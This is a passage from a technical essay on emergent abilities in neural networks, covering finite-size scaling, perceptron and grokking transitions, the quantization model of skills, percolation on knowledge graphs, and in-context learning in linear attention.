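Suppose that a larger λ makes the task easier, that the margin is λ − λ_c, and that the three errors add up to 2/√s. The ability is assured when the margin exceeds the total error, which requires s > 400 for a task 0.1 above the threshold and s > 1,600 for a task 0.05 above it. At a fixed size s, the ability is therefore not assured in a band of width 2/√s above the threshold. The band narrows as s^(−1/2), which corresponds to ν = 2.

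The criterion also shows that a scaling test can mislead if a laboratory adds parameters but keeps the same training data. The architecture error shrinks but the sample error remains, so the transition may stop narrowing and look like a crossover, even if it would have continued to sharpen with more data.

But the criterion does not explain why a score climbs quickly. The total error can shrink steadily while the pass mark turns it into a yes or no, as exact match does. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, because a model with large errors can still pass if those errors do little harm to its performance on the questions in q.

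Zhao gives a bound on the three errors but calls its constants schematic. The bound on the sample error is proportional to N^(−(α+κ)/(2α+2κ+d)), where N is the amount of data, α measures how smooth the target function is, κ is an effect of the architecture and d is the dimension of the data. With α + κ = 2 and d = 20, the exponent is −1/12, so halving the bound would take 4,096 times as much data. Researchers have not established values of α, κ and d for arithmetic in a language model, so they cannot use the bound to calculate when GPT-3 should learn to add.

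### A network with a proven jump

The perceptron with binary weights has a true transition. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. A "teacher" perceptron with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron of the same kind must work out the teacher's weights from these labelled examples. The size s is N, and the task condition λ is the number of examples per weight.

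In the limit of large N, a typical student that fits all the examples gets about 26% of new ones wrong just below 1.25 examples per weight, and none wrong above it. Géza Györgyi derived this in *First-order transition to perfect generalization in a neural network with binary synapses* (1990), and Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby analysed it further in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992). Both papers used the replica method, which was not rigorous, but Barbier and colleagues later proved the formula it gives for a broad class of models, including this one, in *Optimal errors and phase transitions in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019).

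The jump occurs because students that are almost right are easy to rule out. With 10,000 weights, a student with a single wrong weight disagrees with the teacher on about 0.64% of inputs. Over 12,500 examples, it would average about 80 mistakes, so its chance of making none is roughly e^(−80). The last students to be ruled out have many wrong weights. Each is even less likely to fit all the examples, but there are exponentially more of them. Once they are all ruled out, only the teacher's own weights remain, and the error drops straight from 26% to zero.

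A simple count comes close to the right threshold. The average number of surviving students that differ from the teacher in a fraction h of their weights is about

exp(N[H(h) + λ ln(1 − θ/π)])

where H(h) = −h ln h − (1 − h) ln(1 − h) and θ = arccos(1 − 2h). The first term counts the students, and the second gives the chance that one of them fits every example. For h = 0.15, the bracket is 0.058 at λ = 1.25 and −0.015 at λ = 1.5. Above about 1.45, it is negative for every h greater than zero, so wrong students die out as N grows. The exact threshold is lower because a few unlucky sets of examples leave a huge number of survivors and inflate the average.

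If the weights can be any real number, a student can approach the teacher by small adjustments, and the error falls gradually. With binary weights, a practical method may fail to find the answer even when there are enough examples. The fast algorithm that Barbier and colleagues studied needs about 1.49 examples per weight. Between 1.25 and 1.49, the sample is already large enough, and the remaining error is what Zhao would call optimisation error.

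### Measurements in trained networks

Seidler and Abel (2025), in *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, measured the width of the transition directly against parameter count, though in convolutional image classifiers rather than language models. They added noise to pictures until the networks could no longer recognise them. Over three orders of magnitude in parameter count, the width scaled roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.27, which corresponds to ν of about 3.7. A tenfold larger network therefore had a transition about 1.9 times narrower. The smallest networks, with about 10,000 parameters, classified poorly even without noise, which makes their transitions harder to interpret.

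The most careful test in transformers concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo a prime p, varying p and the fraction of all possible sums used for training. Their main sweep covered 13 primes and 10 fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. A second sweep near the threshold covered six primes and 11 fractions.

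They did not use accuracy as their observable. They measured how far the variation in the network's internal activity was concentrated in five directions, on sums kept out of training. This quantity, m, changed more sharply at larger p. To find a common threshold, they used a version of the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ ÷ (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the brackets denote averages over seeds. The curves for different primes crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the main sweep and 0.42 in the second. The peak variance between seeds also fitted a power law in p better than a formula that levels off. This is good evidence against that formula, though other kinds of crossover remain possible.

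Bi and colleagues judged their data collapse unreliable and left open whether the transition is continuous or abrupt. Their primes span only a 7.5-fold range, from 53 to 397. If the true ν were 2 and the widths at the two ends each had an error of 20%, the estimate of ν could easily fall between 1.6 and 2.8.

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an exponent for grokking in a two-layer perceptron. For each of seven values of p, they recorded the epoch at which runs first reached 50% accuracy and measured its spread between seeds, relative to its average. This spread narrowed with ν = 1.40. They also merged the network's 500 neurons into 250 pairs and estimated how this step changed the strength of their interactions, which gave ν = 1.44. Rescaling with ν = 1.44 collapsed the seven curves. The agreement is impressive, but the second calculation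 rests on several choices, such as arranging the neurons along a line.

In both studies of modular addition, "size" means the size of the task. Bi and colleagues kept the transformer fixed and argued that adding width or layers would change the kind of system, not just enlarge it. That choice is defensible for studying grokking, but it leaves open whether larger models have sharper transitions. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) varied the model size from 0.82 million to 85 million parameters. It used only three sizes and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and describes this grid as insufficient for a full collapse.

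Other collapses in transformers concern different quantities. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) collapses the loss curves of GPT-2-style models but does not involve a transition in an ability. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports finite-size scaling for the sizes of "avalanches" during training. Lubana and colleagues obtained an exponent of about 1.5 by collapsing curves from their percolation experiments, but this exponent describes where the transition occurs, not how wide it is.

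Studies of full-size language models mostly report where performance breaks down. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) increased the number of things a model had to track and reported thresholds of 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. These models differ in training and architecture as well as size, so they don't form the controlled series that finite-size scaling needs.

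*Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) found no simple relation to size within single model families. As logic problems got harder, the Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters each had two ranges of sharp decline, while those with 1 and 27 billion each had one. In *Latent Object Permanence*, Alpay and Kilictas (2026) write the scaling ansatz for language models, using the number of parameters as the size and depth within the network as λ. They present it as a hypothesis and report no measured exponents.

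### The claimed critical size of 7 billion parameters

Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, claim that transformers go through a transition at about 7 billion parameters. They treat each token as a spin in the O(N) model, a physics model of interacting arrows, and define the energy of a text from the dot products between all pairs of its token vectors. They interpret lower energy as a sign that the text is more meaningful to the model.

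Sun and Haghighat had six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, generate 1,024 tokens at various sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random. At every size, the text turned to nonsense at a temperature of about 1.2. Above that temperature, the energy fell again in the three smaller models and stayed high in the three larger ones. Sun and Haghighat conclude that only the larger models can detect that their output is nonsense, and call this an emergent ability.

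The data do not establish a critical size. No model between 3 and 7 billion parameters was tested, so the change could have come anywhere in that range, gradually or suddenly. Sun and Haghighat fit exponents for energy against temperature at each size, but they do not report a width or exponent for the change with model size, or a collapse across sizes. Versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics and code changed at the same size, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same family.

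A simpler possible explanation is that the split between smaller and larger models reflects a design choice by Qwen's developers. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), models with up to 3 billion parameters use one table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them, while those with 7 billion or more use two separate tables. Sun and Haghighat place the transition between these two groups. At a very high temperature, a model picks tokens almost uniformly at random. If the energy uses the input vectors, as Sun and Haghighat's definitions suggest, it then depends almost entirely on the input table rather than on what the network computes. Training two models of the same size, one with a shared table and one with separate tables, could test this explanation.

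### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have shown that the transition in a language model's ability narrows according to a power law as the model grows, or that curves from models of different sizes fall onto one curve when rescaled with a single threshold and exponent. Zhao lists proving finite-size exponents for attention-based models as an open problem, except for linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse.

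The experiment is feasible with small transformers. Five model sizes, each four times the last, would span a 256-fold range, and with ν = 2 the width of the transition would shrink 16-fold. Testing eleven task conditions with 20 seeds at each size would take 1,100 training runs, compared with the 9,800 that Bi and colleagues used for addition alone.

For larger models, it would take less compute to vary a task condition that can be changed after training, such as the length of a list or the amount of noise in a question. Each trained model then provides a whole curve. The public PolyPythias models, with ten runs at each size, could be used for a first attempt on any task easy enough for them to learn.

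## Deriving a jump from skills learned one at a time

Mathematicians can derive the jump in the perceptron with binary weights, but that perceptron learns only one task. A language model learns a vast number of things in a single training run, so a theory of emergence in language models has to explain how single abilities can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

Zhilin Zhao recommends starting with a toy model that is much simpler than a language model but still contains a real bottleneck. The toy model should provide the threshold, the width of the transition and the mechanism behind it. The predicted curve can then be drawn and compared with measurements.

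### Smooth loss from separate skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn in indivisible pieces, or skills, which they called quanta. A skill might be a single fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. They assumed that a network has either learned a skill or not, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies with which predictions use the skills follow a power law. If p_k is the share of predictions that use the k-th most common skill, then

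p_k = k^(−(α+1)) ÷ ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose that every prediction uses exactly one skill, and that the average loss on those predictions is b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards. A network with the n most common skills then has the loss

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) ÷ (α ζ(α+1))

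The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The excess loss, L_n − a, is therefore proportional to n^(−α).

With α = 1, ζ(2) is about 1.645. The last column of the table assumes that a network needs 1,000 examples of a skill to learn it:

| Skills learned (n) | Excess loss left | Drop due to the n-th skill | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% | 1,600 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 160,000 |
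| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% | 16 million |

Learning the hundredth skill lowers the average loss by an amount too small to see on a graph, but on the questions that need that skill, the loss drops from b to a in one step. The average loss curve can therefore look smooth even when all of the improvement comes from sudden drops like this one.

If a network needs τ examples of a skill, the threshold for learning that skill is a training set of about τ/p_k examples. The earlier hypothetical about sums that involve carrying used this rule. Setting the threshold equal to D shows that the number of skills learned from D examples, n, grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, excess loss falls with the same exponent in training steps. If each skill instead takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and excess loss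 falls as N^(−α).

The quantization model assumes the width of the jump instead of deriving it. A random training set widens the jump slightly, because the number of examples of each skill varies by chance. If a skill requires τ = 1,000 examples, the probability of having enough goes from 10% to 90% as the data grow by about 8%. The model also does not describe how a network learns a skill.

### Multitask sparse parity

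Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task, multitask sparse parity, in which the separate skills are known. Each input is 600 bits long. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask uses its own set of three of these random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the three are on and 0 otherwise. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

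In a parity task, the answer may depend on three positions out of 100, which can be chosen in 161,700 ways. A network that has found two of the right positions still cannot do better than guessing, because the third bit flips the answer half the time.

The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. Michaud and colleagues plotted the loss on each subtask separately and found that it stayed flat and then fell steeply, generally earlier for more common subtasks. The average loss over all the subtasks declined smoothly, roughly as a power law in model size, data and training steps. This shows that the proposed process can happen in a real network when the data have the right structure.

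The exponents matched the theory less well. A subtask ten times rarer should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about 6.5 times as long. The loss fell as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.45, where the theory predicts 0.29. Michaud and colleagues attribute the steeper fall to the quick learning of rare subtasks, but that alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. The rest may come from having just 500 subtasks, since the loss has to reach its minimum once the network has learned the last one.

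### An exact solution

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supplied the missing width and mechanism for this task. They gave their model a ready-made function g_k for each skill. This function returns the correct parity, written as +1 or −1, on inputs for subtask k and 0 on all others. The model's output is

f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + … + a_N b_N g_N

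and the target is the same sum with every product a_k b_k equal to a constant S. The product R_k = a_k b_k, called the skill strength, therefore has to grow from nearly 0 to S. Since no input involves two skills, each strength evolves independently. If a_k and b_k start out equal and training reduces the squared error in very small steps at learning rate η, then with plentiful data

dR_k/dT = 2η p_k R_k (S − R_k)

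R_k/S = 1 ÷ (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) e^(−2η p_k S T))

where T is training time and R_k(0) is the starting strength. The result is an S-shaped curve. The gradient for a_k is proportional to b_k, and the gradient for b_k is proportional to a_k, so while both are small, both grow slowly. Growth in one speeds up growth in the other until the product approaches S and the error runs out. The two numbers play the part of two layers in a network.

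A skill reaches half strength at

T = ln(S/R_k(0) − 1) ÷ (2η p_k S)

This threshold is proportional to 1/p_k, and so to k^(α+1). Each skill takes a training time of 4.39 ÷ (2η p_k S) to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength. If every skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, total training time grows 1.9-fold during each skill's rise. If every skill starts at a millionth, total training time grows 1.4-fold.

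Rare skills rise later than common ones, but their curves have exactly the same shape on a logarithmic time axis. Adding more skills to the model does not make the curves steeper, so by the standard of finite-size scaling, these rises during training are steep but are not phase transitions.

Nam and colleagues also proved that the model's total loss follows power laws with the exponents that Michaud and colleagues had derived more loosely. They added an exponent for compute, defined as model size times training time (N × T). For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when the model trains just long enough to learn the rarest skill it has room for. The loss then falls as compute to the power −α/(α+2). For α = 1, the exponents are −1 for size, −1/2 for data and for time, and −1/3 for compute.

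### How closely networks followed the solution

A real network has to discover the parity functions that Nam and colleagues built into their model. As *Position* (2025) restates it, the basic model learns a skill if and only if the training set contains an example of that skill and the model includes its function. Real networks need many examples and several neurons per skill. Nam and colleagues therefore added one constant for each resource, fitted the constants to networks trained on a single skill, and used them to predict the curves for networks trained on five skills with α = 0.6.

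| Resource | Constant from one skill | How the five-skill networks differed from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Learning is 22 times slower than with built-in functions | Skills appeared on time but took longer to reach full strength |
| Data | 800 examples per skill | The rise was more abrupt |
| Hidden neurons | 4 per skill | Results varied widely between runs |

With α = 0.6, the fifth skill should take about 13 times as long to appear as the first. The predictions of when skills would appear in training were close, though nothing had been fitted to the later skills. A plausible cause of the slow finish is that a network uses several neurons to compute one parity, and these neurons mature at different speeds.

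The extended model predicts that a skill's strength after d examples is S(1 − √(1 − d/800)), for d up to 800. This is 29% of S at 400 examples and 50% at 600. Real networks learned less from a handful of examples than the model predicts. Nam and colleagues suggest that the networks treat the few examples of a rare skill as noise in the more common skills.

The results for network size resemble those from the earlier experiments with random seeds. The theory predicts that a network with 10 hidden neurons will learn the first two skills fully and the third to half strength. In nine of ten runs, the third skill reached between 52% and 92% of full strength, though one of those nine networks learned almost none of the second skill. In the remaining run, the network learned the fourth skill instead of the third. The theory is therefore more accurate for the typical network than for any particular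 one.

Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer on five skills with α = 0.9. The time at which each skill reached 5% of full strength grew roughly as k^1.9, as predicted. This extends the result to another architecture, but not to language, because the task was still parity.

### The search for skills in language models

To look for separate skills in text, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to and from vectors. Across the six smallest models, average loss fell as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent (α) of 0.083. They left out the largest model because it did not fit the trend. Under the quantization model, this exponent means that halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills and parameters.

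The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, as it would if a single skill determined the prediction. Michaud and colleagues called these tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene. On most tokens the loss improved at several sizes, and they called these polygenic because many skills might each contribute a little. The same idea might explain scores on breakthroughness, the measure of sudden improvement used for BIG-bench. A task would score high if it depended on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same scale, and low if models learn its skills at widely different scales.

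Each model size had only one training run, so a sharp drop in loss on one token could be noise, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledged. Researchers could now check this for the smaller models using the repeated runs in PolyPythias. The losses also did not separate into learned and unlearned groups, unlike in sparse parity.

For their second method, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted almost perfectly and computed the gradient for each, which measures how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each parameter. Two predictions that rely on the same component should have similar gradients, so they grouped the tokens by how similar their gradients were. Many of the 400 groups made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a sequence. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the groups often don't correspond to skills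 a person could interpret, and that one can identify them only after training.

If the groups are skills, their sizes should follow the assumed power law. The sizes had a slope of −1.24 when plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, while the loss curve implied a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and called the two slopes roughly compatible.

This is a weak test. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, at which halving the excess loss takes 18 times as many skills rather than 4,200 times. The same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4. If it made slopes too shallow by the same amount on text, the true slope would be around −1.5, which is further from the prediction.

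### The assumption of discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues called discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption" and noted that a smooth process might explain language models more simply than many tiny steps. Polygenic tokens make the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to any gradual curve.

A comparison by Nam and colleagues shows that power laws in the loss are no evidence for jumps. They replaced each product a_k b_k with a single number, which gives

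R_k = S(1 − e^(−η p_k T))

In this linear version, every skill improves from the start of training, and going from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold increase in training time. The total loss still follows the same power laws in time, data and size. The two-layer product is therefore needed for the S-shaped curves over time but not for the power laws, which require only separate skills with the right frequencies. With suitable extensions, the linear version also has the same jumps in data and size, so those jumps come from the separate skill functions rather than the layers.

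Other theories explain smooth scaling without skills that arrive one by one. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* starts from superposition, the idea that a language model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Part of the loss then falls in inverse proportion to the model's width, as the interference weakens. Another part falls because layers average out one another's errors. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* traces both discrete skills and gradual improvement to the structure of the data. Separate clusters of data would produce discrete skills, while data that form one connected surface would produce gradual improvement.

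Later work gives some support for discreteness. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) split language-model loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. This makes it likely that some skills in language models arrive abruptly, but it does not establish the quantization model's assumption that all of them do.

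### Frequency, difficulty and limited data

We would expect models to learn skills in order of frequency if all skills were equally hard and equally useful, but real skills differ in both respects. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which compares language-model architectures, lets each skill have its own requirements. If skill k is used in a fraction p_k of predictions and needs T_k relevant tokens, a model can learn it only from a training set of at least T_k/p_k tokens. A skill used in 1% of predictions that needs 100,000 relevant tokens becomes learnable at 10 million tokens. A skill used in only 0.1% of predictions that needs 1,000 relevant tokens becomes learnable at 1 million, so the rarer skill can be learned first. The threshold may also depend on the architecture, since one that can express a skill more easily may learn it sooner.

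The theory is less affected when skills differ in usefulness. Michaud and colleagues worked out a case in which rarer skills reduce the loss more each time they are used, and found a power law with a slowly varying correction.

The derivation also makes the simplifying assumption that data and model size separately limit the number of skills a model learns. In practice, larger networks often learn more from the same data, so developers can trade one for the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization argument to motivate a joint law for data and size. Repeating a training set does not add new examples of rare skills, so a larger model is of limited use without new text.

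### Skills that depend on other skills

The assumption that skills are learned independently is the hardest to defend for language. Someone who can't add single digits can't add three-digit numbers, however many examples they see. Michaud and colleagues suggested that a network of dependencies might describe skills better than a ranked list, and some later work supports this. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites studies in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill, or models learned component tasks before composite ones.

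*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill can set off the learning of the next. The Domino model predicts the same exponent for size and training steps, so the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* reports that the quantization model predicts the size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for steps. It did so in sparse parity but overestimated the exponent for the Pythia models, whose loss fell over training with exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, below the 0.077 that the formula gives for α = 0.083. If skill frequencies are exactly proportional to 1/k, neither model predicts power-law improvement.

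Dependencies between skills can also raise a threshold substantially. Suppose a skill is common enough to learn from 10 million examples, but relies on a rarer one that takes 100 million. Predicting the jump from the first skill's frequency alone would place it ten times too early. If several common skills rely on the same rare one, they could all appear at about the same time.

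## Deriving a jump from connected knowledge and from task variety

In two other models, which Zhilin Zhao lists among the solvable models of emergence, the threshold depends on the training data as a whole rather than on the frequency of a single skill. In one, the threshold is reached when separate facts link up into a single network, and in the other, when the data contain enough different tasks. In both, a developer cannot cross the threshold by adding text that only repeats the same facts or tasks, however much is added.

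### The giant component of a random graph

A graph is a collection of nodes with links between some of them. Suppose a graph has a huge number of nodes and links that join random pairs of them, with an average of c links per node (the mean degree). Erdős and Rényi showed in 1960 that once c exceeds 1, one cluster starts to take up a sizeable share of all the nodes. Mathematicians call this cluster the giant component, and physicists call the transition percolation. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) applies Erdős and Rényi's result to finding faults in networks.

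Someone who follows a link to a new node will find c further links there on average. If c is below 1, the trail soon runs out. If c is above 1, each step tends to reach more nodes than the last, and the trail can go on indefinitely. To find the size of the giant component, let S be its share of the nodes. An average node has cS links to it, and the chance of having none is e^(−cS), so

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

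| Mean degree (c) | Share of nodes in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

The largest cluster grows continuously from zero, so the transition is a sudden change of slope, not a jump like the binary perceptron's. In a graph of n nodes, the change spreads over a range of mean degrees proportional to n^(−1/3), which corresponds to ν = 3 in finite-size scaling. This range shrinks toward zero as the graph grows.

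### Inferring facts from other facts

Lubana and colleagues applied this result to knowledge of which things go together. Their graph has entities, such as "lawyer", on one side and properties, such as "stoic", on the other. An entity and a property are linked if the training text has combined them.

In one example, a man can walk and be stoic, a lawyer can walk, and a telephone can ring. A chain connects the lawyer to walking, walking to the man, and the man to being stoic, but no chain connects the lawyer to ringing. A model could therefore infer that lawyers can be stoic, even though the text never mentions a stoic lawyer.

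Suppose there are E entities and K properties, and the text contains each possible pair with probability p. An entity then has pK properties on average, and each property belongs to pE entities, so two steps from an entity lead to about p²EK other entities. The trail can keep growing if this number exceeds 1, which puts the threshold at

p_c = 1/√(EK)

or √(EK) links in total. With 900 entities and 400 properties, the threshold is about 600 links out of 360,000 possible pairs. The equation for S extends to graphs of this kind, and for a large graph with the same proportions it gives:

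| Links in the text | Share of all pairs in the text | Share of all pairs with a chain between them |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.17% | 0% |
| 660 | 0.18% | 3% |
| 900 | 0.25% | 32% |
| 1,200 | 0.33% | 60% |

A text that mentions only one pair in 300 could thus be enough to infer 60% of them.

### The order in which transformers learned an artificial language

Lubana and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by training small two-block transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties. The entities and properties were divided into ten non-overlapping classes, and only 15% of the valid pairs within a class could appear in a sentence. Most training examples were ordinary sentences, but a tenth required the model to unscramble a sentence and another tenth to build one from given words. Every batch was new, so the number of training steps measures the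 amount of data. The curves are averages over three seeds.

The models learned grammar first, within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps they learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs, and their score on this rose suddenly from almost zero to perfect. The loss dropped at the same time, so exact-match scoring did not create the jump. Unscrambling and sentence-building improved soon after.

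The models took much longer to learn which descriptions fit which entities. Their score stayed slightly above 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, until around 10,000 steps, then climbed to between 30 and 35%. Lubana and colleagues calculated that a model relying on memorised pairs would have scored about 15%, and 20% at best, so their models must have inferred some pairs they had never seen. Percolation is meant to explain this late climb, which was a change of slope, after which the score grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

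### The square-root shift

If each training step adds the same number of links, the climb should begin after a number of steps proportional to √(EK), so quadrupling the number of descriptive properties, K, should double the wait. Lubana and colleagues varied K, and when they divided the step counts by √K, the start of the climb lined up across languages. Grammar and the rules for verbs, which do not involve descriptive properties, appeared at the same time regardless of K. This is good evidence because the theory predicted both the delay and which abilities would be unaffected.

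The theory predicts how the transition moves much better than it predicts where the transition occurs. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, √(EK) is about 4,025 links. Dividing them into ten classes doesn't change the total, because each class needs about 402 links. The grammar produces roughly two descriptions for every three sentences. With 100 sentences per batch, the text would contain enough links after about 60 steps, long before step 10,000.

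A model might need to see a pair more than once before it learns the link, which would explain some of the delay. But if learning a link takes two sightings, the predicted wait grows as K^0.75 instead of K^0.5, because repeated sightings of the same pair become rarer as the number of pairs grows.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with percolation is exact only if a model can follow chains of any length. If a model can make only one inference of the kind that connects the lawyer to being stoic, it needs about (EK)^(2/3) links to reach most of the properties, and the wait grows as K^0.67. When K quadruples, the wait grows by a factor of 2, 2.5 or 2.8, depending on which of the three exponents is right. Curves that line up by eye are weak evidence for one exponent over another, so a fitted exponent with an error bar would be a better test.

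Percolation does not explain the results for unscrambling, one of the abilities that Wei and colleagues saw jump in language models. On sentences with descriptions, the point where unscrambling began to improve shifted as K^1.5, where K is the number of properties, so quadrupling K would delay it eightfold. Even a model that had to learn every pair of entity and property separately would need only about four times as much data. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for descriptions stayed at 0.5. They suspect that learning the unscrambling procedure interacts with the complexity of the language, but they leave the explanation to future work.

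### How percolation could fail in a language model

The percolation model captures the important fact that training text covers only a tiny fraction of the valid combinations of words, but it leaves out the uneven frequencies of real words. Under the general formula that Lubana and colleagues derive, unevenness lowers the threshold, p_c. If half the entities could have 10 properties and half could have 190, instead of 100 each, p_c would fall by about a quarter.

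The artificial language also has perfectly separate classes, unlike real language. Lawyers and telephones can both be old, and one such link is enough to join two giant clusters. A model that accepted every chain of links would infer that lawyers can ring, so real models must take into account how many links two things share. Lubana and colleagues point out that the threshold for statistically distinguishing classes scales in the same way as p_c, so the square-root rule might still hold when classes overlap.

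A direct test would keep the number of sentences and distinct pairs the same but choose the pairs so that each class splits into two halves with no links between them. If a model combined entities from one half with properties from the other as readily as before, connectedness would not be the cause. Another test could compare removing the best-connected properties from the training text with removing random ones. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* notes that deleting the best-connected nodes of such a network breaks up its giant component far faster than deleting nodes at random. Removing the best-connected properties should therefore delay the transition more, even if other sentences replace the lost text.

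Some experiments with more realistic data also found thresholds. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work by Abramov and colleagues (2025), who added facts to a real-world set and produced a delayed improvement in reasoning that combines several facts. Percolation predicts this, but so do other explanations. The same survey describes a study by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed synthetic biographies into a large collection of web text. Knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly with both model size and the share of biographies in the mixture, and the changes were also visible in the loss. This threshold in the data is for acquiring facts, which need not involve connecting them.

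### Prompts that contain a regression problem

The second model concerns in-context learning. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), Yue M. Lu, Letey and colleagues asked how many different tasks a model must train on before it can solve new ones from examples in the prompt.

Each prompt contains ℓ solved examples, followed by an input without its answer. An input x is a list of d random numbers, and its answer is a weighted sum of them plus some noise:

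y = w·x + noise

The list of weights, w, is the task. It stays the same within a prompt and can change from one prompt to the next. For example, if d = 2 and w = (2, −1), the input (3, 1) has the answer 5, apart from noise. The model has to work out w from the examples and apply it to the last input.

Yue Lu and colleagues train a model on n prompts, all with tasks from a fixed list of k tasks. They test it on new prompts in two ways, with tasks from the list and with new tasks. An ideal memoriser compares the examples in a prompt with every task on the list and averages the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit better. It does very well on tasks from the list and badly on new ones. An ideal solver does not use the list. It uses ridge regression, which finds weights that fit the examples while keeping the weights small, and its average error is the same on both tests.

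The network is a single layer of linear attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens by multiplying them in pairs. The linear version omits softmax, the step that turns the results into positive weights adding up to 1. With a few further simplifications, the network's answer for the last input x is

ŷ = x·Γh

Here h summarizes the examples. It consists of (d/ℓ)(y₁x₁ + … + y_ℓx_ℓ), which is a rough estimate of w, and the average of the squared answers. Γ is a table of d × (d + 1) numbers that training adjusts. If Γ passes on the estimate of w unchanged, the network will solve any task, given a long enough prompt. Finding the best Γ for the training prompts is a ridge regression, which is why the model can be solved.

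### The joint limit

Yue Lu and colleagues let everything grow together, with

ℓ/d → α, k/d → κ, n/d² → τ

The number of examples needed to estimate d unknown weights and the number of tasks needed to cover d directions are both proportional to d. Γ has about d² entries, so the number of prompts needed to train it is proportional to d². For d = 100, setting α, κ and τ to 1 means 100 examples per prompt, 100 tasks and 10,000 training prompts.

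The quantity to watch is the error on new tasks minus the error on tasks from the list. It is near zero for a solver and large for a memoriser. If prompts are very long and training data plentiful, so that α and τ both go to infinity with τ/α = c, then for noise of variance ρ

gap = (1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ < 1

gap = 0 if κ > 1

Without noise, the gap at d = 100 is 0.9 for 10 tasks, 0.5 for 50, 0.1 for 90 and zero for more than 100. For comparison, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

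The threshold is the point at which the list of training tasks covers every direction. With 100 directions, a list of 50 tasks covers only 50, and training does not push Γ to pass on anything in the others. On average, half of a new task lies in those other directions, and the network misses that half. Once the list covers all 100, the same Γ works for tasks on and off the list. An ideal memoriser, by contrast, would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with d.

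This is a real transition in the limit, but it is not very sudden. Reducing the gap from 0.9 to 0.1 takes nine times as many tasks, so the transition would fail a test that requires the change to happen within a factor of four. With prompts of finite length, the corner at κ = 1 also becomes a smooth curve.

The same theory contains a much steeper change that could easily mislead. With many tasks, long prompts, noise of 0.01 and no penalty on large entries in Γ, the error on new tasks at d = 100 is:

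| Training prompts | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.52 |
| 9,000 | 0.20 |
| 9,900 | 1.01 |
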